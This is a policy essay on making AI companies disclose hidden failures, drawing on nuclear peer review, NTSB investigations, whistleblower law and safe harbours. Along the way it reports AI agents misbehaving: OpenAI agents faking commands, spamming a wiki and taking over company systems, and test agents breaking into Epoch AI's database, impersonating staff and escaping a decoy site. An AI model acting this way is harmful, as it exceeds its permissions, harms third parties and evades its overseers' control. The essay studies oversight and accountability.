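That December, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It inspects each plant about every two years with a team that includes staff from other companies. The team watches people work, writes a confidential report and rates the plant. INPO shares the ratings with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know its rating. The ratings also affect what a company pays the industry's mutual insurer. INPO also analyses mishaps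 and sends the lessons to every member.

Peer review makes it more likely that someone outside the company will find a failure, and it adds a penalty when they do. Member companies have a selfish reason to pay for it because they fear one another's accidents.

American reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns by the 1990s than in 1980. INPO probably helped, but the federal regulator had also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is a better test of what INPO could do alone. INPO criticised its management for years with little effect. In 1987 the regulator shut the plant down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left. The board seems to have taken INPO much more seriously once the plant was losing money.

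Peer review can also miss serious faults. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO's teams and the regulator's inspectors had both missed the damage as it built up over several years.

An industry's self-regulation may achieve little without credible penalties. In 2000 the management researchers Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the toxic releases of members and non-members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme between 1987 and 1996. Members did not improve faster, and some results suggested that they improved more slowly. The programme had no independent inspectors in those years and did not expel members for breaking its rules. King and Lenox argued that this let companies with poor records join for the reputation and change little.

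Its effect on accidents may have been better. In 2013 the economists Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents at a plant by about 69%. In a companion study, they found that members' plants polluted more than similar non-members' plants. An explosion makes the news and hurts the whole industry, while routine pollution usually does neither, so members may have worked hardest to prevent what outsiders would notice. If the accident estimate is right, safer plants could also help explain why chemical accidents did less damage to competitors after 1989.

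AI developers could copy the insurance part of the nuclear model. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) proposes a mutual insurer, owned by the developers it covers, that would enforce standards and review incidents. Each developer would then have its own money at stake in its rivals' safety. Dattani works for a company that specialises in AI insurance and so has an interest in the proposal.

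Competition would make it harder for AI developers to copy INPO. In 1979 most American electricity companies were regional monopolies and had little to lose by showing an engineer from another state how they ran a plant. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and an inspector from a rival could learn valuable secrets. Independent experts could inspect them instead, but the developers would have to trust those experts with their secrets.

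### The Frontier Model Forum's private channel

AI developers already have a private way to warn one another. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about safety. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a pilot involving Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share three kinds of information:

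- weaknesses in their models, such as ways to get round safeguards
- threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models
- dangerous abilities, such as hacking, helping to develop biological weapons or acting autonomously

Companies may use what they learn only for listed purposes, such as testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. The Frontier Model Forum says the first year produced concrete safety improvements, but its brief gives no examples that an outsider could check.

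A private channel can spread a lesson sooner than a public report. A developer can use one to warn its competitors about a weakness before anyone has repaired it, when a public report could help attackers exploit it. A private warning also harms the developer less, because customers don't hear it.

The events of summer 2026 suggest that the companies' channel for sharing information did not replace public disclosure. Some OpenAI staff knew by late May that its agents were misbehaving. Anthropic belonged to the same sharing agreement, but it searched its own tests in response to OpenAI's public announcement in July. OpenAI may have shared an earlier warning that Anthropic did not connect with those tests, but neither company has published what they told each other.

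The channel could also keep some failures from the public. The forum's brief does not list telling customers or journalists among the permitted uses. In the earlier example, the threat of a rival revealing a failure could persuade the company to disclose it first. A rival that learned of the failure through the channel might have promised not to reveal it, which would remove the threat.

The forum argues that sharing information should not trigger a duty to report it to the government, because companies would share less if it did. That concern is reasonable, but a company that was already required to report a failure should still have to report it after sharing it privately. Members could also publish an anonymised account once they had repaired the fault, even if readers could sometimes guess which company was involved.

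Many of the people who need a warning are outside the forum, including the teacher whose chemistry wiki OpenAI's agents used. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites University of Toronto research in which freely available models powered a computer worm that adapted as it spread. Anyone can run such a model on their own machine, so the largest developers may never see what it does.

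### What makes an investigator independent

Investigators usually arrive after a failure is known, but by asking what the company knew beforehand, they can also expose warnings and earlier failures that the company would rather keep quiet. The National Transportation Safety Board did this after Uber's fatal crash and SpaceShipTwo's break-up.

Congress created the board in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, whose agencies it often had to criticise, and passed a law in 1974 separating it from the department. The board has five members, no more than three from one political party. It can demand documents and testimony, but it can't write regulations or fine companies. Plaintiffs suing for damages can't use its reports on the causes of accidents, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate.

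The board still needs companies' engineers to explain their machines, so it lets companies join its investigations but excludes their lawyers and insurers. This lets a manufacturer try to influence the analysis of its own product. The board can respond when a company abuses its position. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information about the panel that blew out of a 737 in flight, because Boeing gave reporters details without permission.

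The National Transportation Safety Board's independence doesn't guarantee that anyone will follow its advice. In 1972 a cargo door came off a DC-10 over Ontario, and the board recommended changes to the door. The FAA let the manufacturer make changes voluntarily instead of ordering them. In March 1974 the same type of door failed on another DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died. The board's independence isn't entirely secure, either. In May 2025 President Trump removed its vice-chair, Alvin Brown, who sued to get the job back.

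No similar body investigates AI failures. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its key findings and invited METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, to examine how its agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of that examination.

| | National Transportation Safety Board | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
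|---|---|---|
| Who set the scope | The board | OpenAI, which set the dates and seven questions |
| Access to evidence | The board can demand it | OpenAI chose what to provide |
| Control of the report | The board | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the broad scope and terms |
| Money | Public funds | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |

OpenAI let three researchers investigate at its offices, though it did not have to. They had planned to spend two days there but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice. It also gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and records of about 1,300 agents' actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 7% of the records they evaluated contained faked commands.

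But the terms left out much of what outsiders wanted to know. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records came from the last week of that period. It excluded the agents' earlier misbehaviour in training, the takeover of OpenAI's own systems, the company's handling of the breach and its plans to prevent another. The researchers couldn't run the internal model mainly responsible, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers.

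The dates also excluded almost everything that OpenAI's agents had done on the German wiki. METR published its report nine days before Reuters revealed the wiki. If the researchers had been free to ask for records from May and June, they might have found the wiki first.

METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it. OpenAI limited the published report to 30 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The researchers also admit that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. But unlike the safety board, an investigator who needs a company's permission to return has a reason to go easy on it.

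On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI asking why it had provided data for such a short period and whether it had refused any requests. He has proposed a law that would require independent audits. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the findings. GovAI proposes making independent investigations compulsory for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It would also require developers to plan repairs and would have someone check that they carried them out, which METR and Redwood had no power to do.

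### Victims and researchers who look for themselves

Victims, outside researchers and employees can directly raise q, the probability that a hidden failure is exposed. In the invented example, the owner of a website has a 0.20 chance of noticing a break-in and tracing it to the company, outside researchers have a 0.15 chance of finding it, and there is a 0.10 chance that an employee leaks it. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them exposes the break-in is 0.39. That is above the 0.35 threshold at which disclosure becomes the company's better choice, although each chance alone is well below it.

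A case from October 2026 shows how a company might behave when exposure is almost certain. Trajectory Labs, which tests AI models, gave some agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the website of the research group Epoch AI, tried to break into its database and impersonated its staff. Trajectory Labs redirected them to a copy of the site, but they got back to the real one twice.

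Trajectory Labs and Epoch published their accounts on the same day in November. Trajectory Labs described its own mistakes, including a gap in supervision while a manager was on medical leave. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, argues that Trajectory Labs was candid because it knew Epoch would publish. Neely accepts that both organisations also had reputations to protect. A testing company has a particular reason to look honest because its customers pay for results they can trust. A large developer might therefore have behaved differently.

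Searches like Transluce's can't find failures that stay on a developer's own computers, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's notes to itself. A developer could also make its agents harder to trace by removing identifying tags from their web requests. If outside searches make companies better at hiding their agents, q will rise for a while and then fall.

### Employees who speak up

For failures inside a company's own systems, employees may be the only people who can tell outsiders. In 2010 the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. In health care, where an employee who reports fraud against the government can receive part of the money recovered, employees exposed 41%. Most of the named employees lost their jobs or had their duties changed, so protection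 and rewards probably matter a lot.

California's SB 53 bans AI developers from punishing employees who report dangers, provided their work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to act. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give employees who use it monthly updates.

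These limits exclude many of the failures of 2026. An employee who told the attorney general about the German wiki would have struggled to argue that spam on a programmers' website threatened a catastrophe. The law also doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist or an outside researcher, although California's general employment law may protect some reports of lawbreaking to officials.

The EU's whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors as well as employees, and allows them to go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. But it protects only reports about breaches of the law, so if a failure falls under the AI Act's research exemption, an employee may not know whether there was a breach to report.

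### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on it. Jasmine Wang had helped lead work on showing that models were safe.

OpenAI said the three researchers had violated its policies on sensitive information, and later called this a breach of trust. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company insisted the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

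A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking information about the model Astra to the press and say they did not go beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders.

- Korbak says the company told him aloud, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR.
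- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. The letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and had senior colleagues' support.
- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says she had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes.

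Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Outsiders can't judge that without seeing the evidence OpenAI relied on. A company that lets outside investigators see unreleased models needs rules about what its staff may share, and a well-meaning employee can break them. But Korbak's account, if accurate, is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement to Forlini, in which the company did not link the dismissals to METR.

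None of the three says OpenAI dismissed them for exposing a failure it was hiding, so this is not a clear case of punishing a whistleblower. The case also shows a gap in SB 53. METR isn't on the law's list of people an employee may safely report to, even when the company has invited METR to investigate.

The effect on the remaining staff doesn't depend entirely on whose account is correct. Korbak et al. say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak because nobody knows what is allowed. In the earlier example, 25 employees each had a two per cent chance of leaking a failure, which gave a q of 0.40. If fear halved each person's chance, q would fall to 0.22, and hiding the failure would become cheaper for the company.

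OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, 2026). Aschenbrenner later said the reason was a safety document he had shared with outside researchers. The three researchers in the later dispute asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, and to keep Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Clear written rules would protect OpenAI's secrets as well as its staff, since people would know in advance what they could share.

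### Rewarding early reports without excusing negligence

A safe harbour reduces the penalty for a company that reports its failure in good faith. Suppose a fine makes up 8 of the 30 that the company loses by disclosing. If the government waives that fine, the threshold falls from 0.35 to 0.26. If it also adds a fine of 20 for hiding a failure, the threshold falls to 0.21.

A company that expects forgiveness may spend less on preventing failures. The FAA has had this problem with a program that spares airlines a fine if they report a violation before the agency discovers it, stop it at once and fix the cause. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines reported that it had missed inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor accepted the report but let the aircraft keep flying, and they made 1,451 more flights. Some of the aircraft had cracks. Two other FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress,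 and Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million.

The scheme's rules were sensible, but the official who applied them was too close to the airline. An AI safe harbour would need someone independent of the company to check that it had stopped the dangerous activity. The safe harbour could waive fines for honest mistakes but still leave the company liable to its victims for any harm. It could also exclude companies that had ignored an obvious danger, as European aviation law does for individuals.

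That exclusion would be hard to apply to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's on-call staff let a hacking test continue after a security alert in June, and a regulator would have to decide whether they had made an honest mistake or disregarded an obvious risk. METR's investigation did not cover the company's handling of the alert.

The reporting deadline also needs care. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to practise on a copy of an American visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model submitted 20 incomplete applications to the real website across May and August. Anthropic itself reported this to the government and disclosed it publicly in October. A deadline that ran from the event could have denied Anthropic protection for a failure it had not yet noticed. Counting from discovery would be fairer, but would reward companies for not looking for failures. The law could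 instead count from when a company that kept proper records and checked them regularly should have found the failure.

When several companies share a fault, the government could give the greatest reward to the first to report it. American competition law does this with cartels, in which companies secretly agree to fix prices. The first member to confess can escape prosecution. After the Justice Department made this protection more certain in 1993, applications for it rose from about one a year to more than one a month. If all six robot makers had found the same faulty component, each would know that a competitor could report it first and claim the reward. But unlike cartel members, the robot makers might not have broken the law, so the government might have no fine to waive.

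Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the White House task force on advanced AI has urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. These limits would apply only to federal penalties. A company could still face action by a state attorney general or a lawsuit from the victim, and its lawyers might advise it to say nothing.
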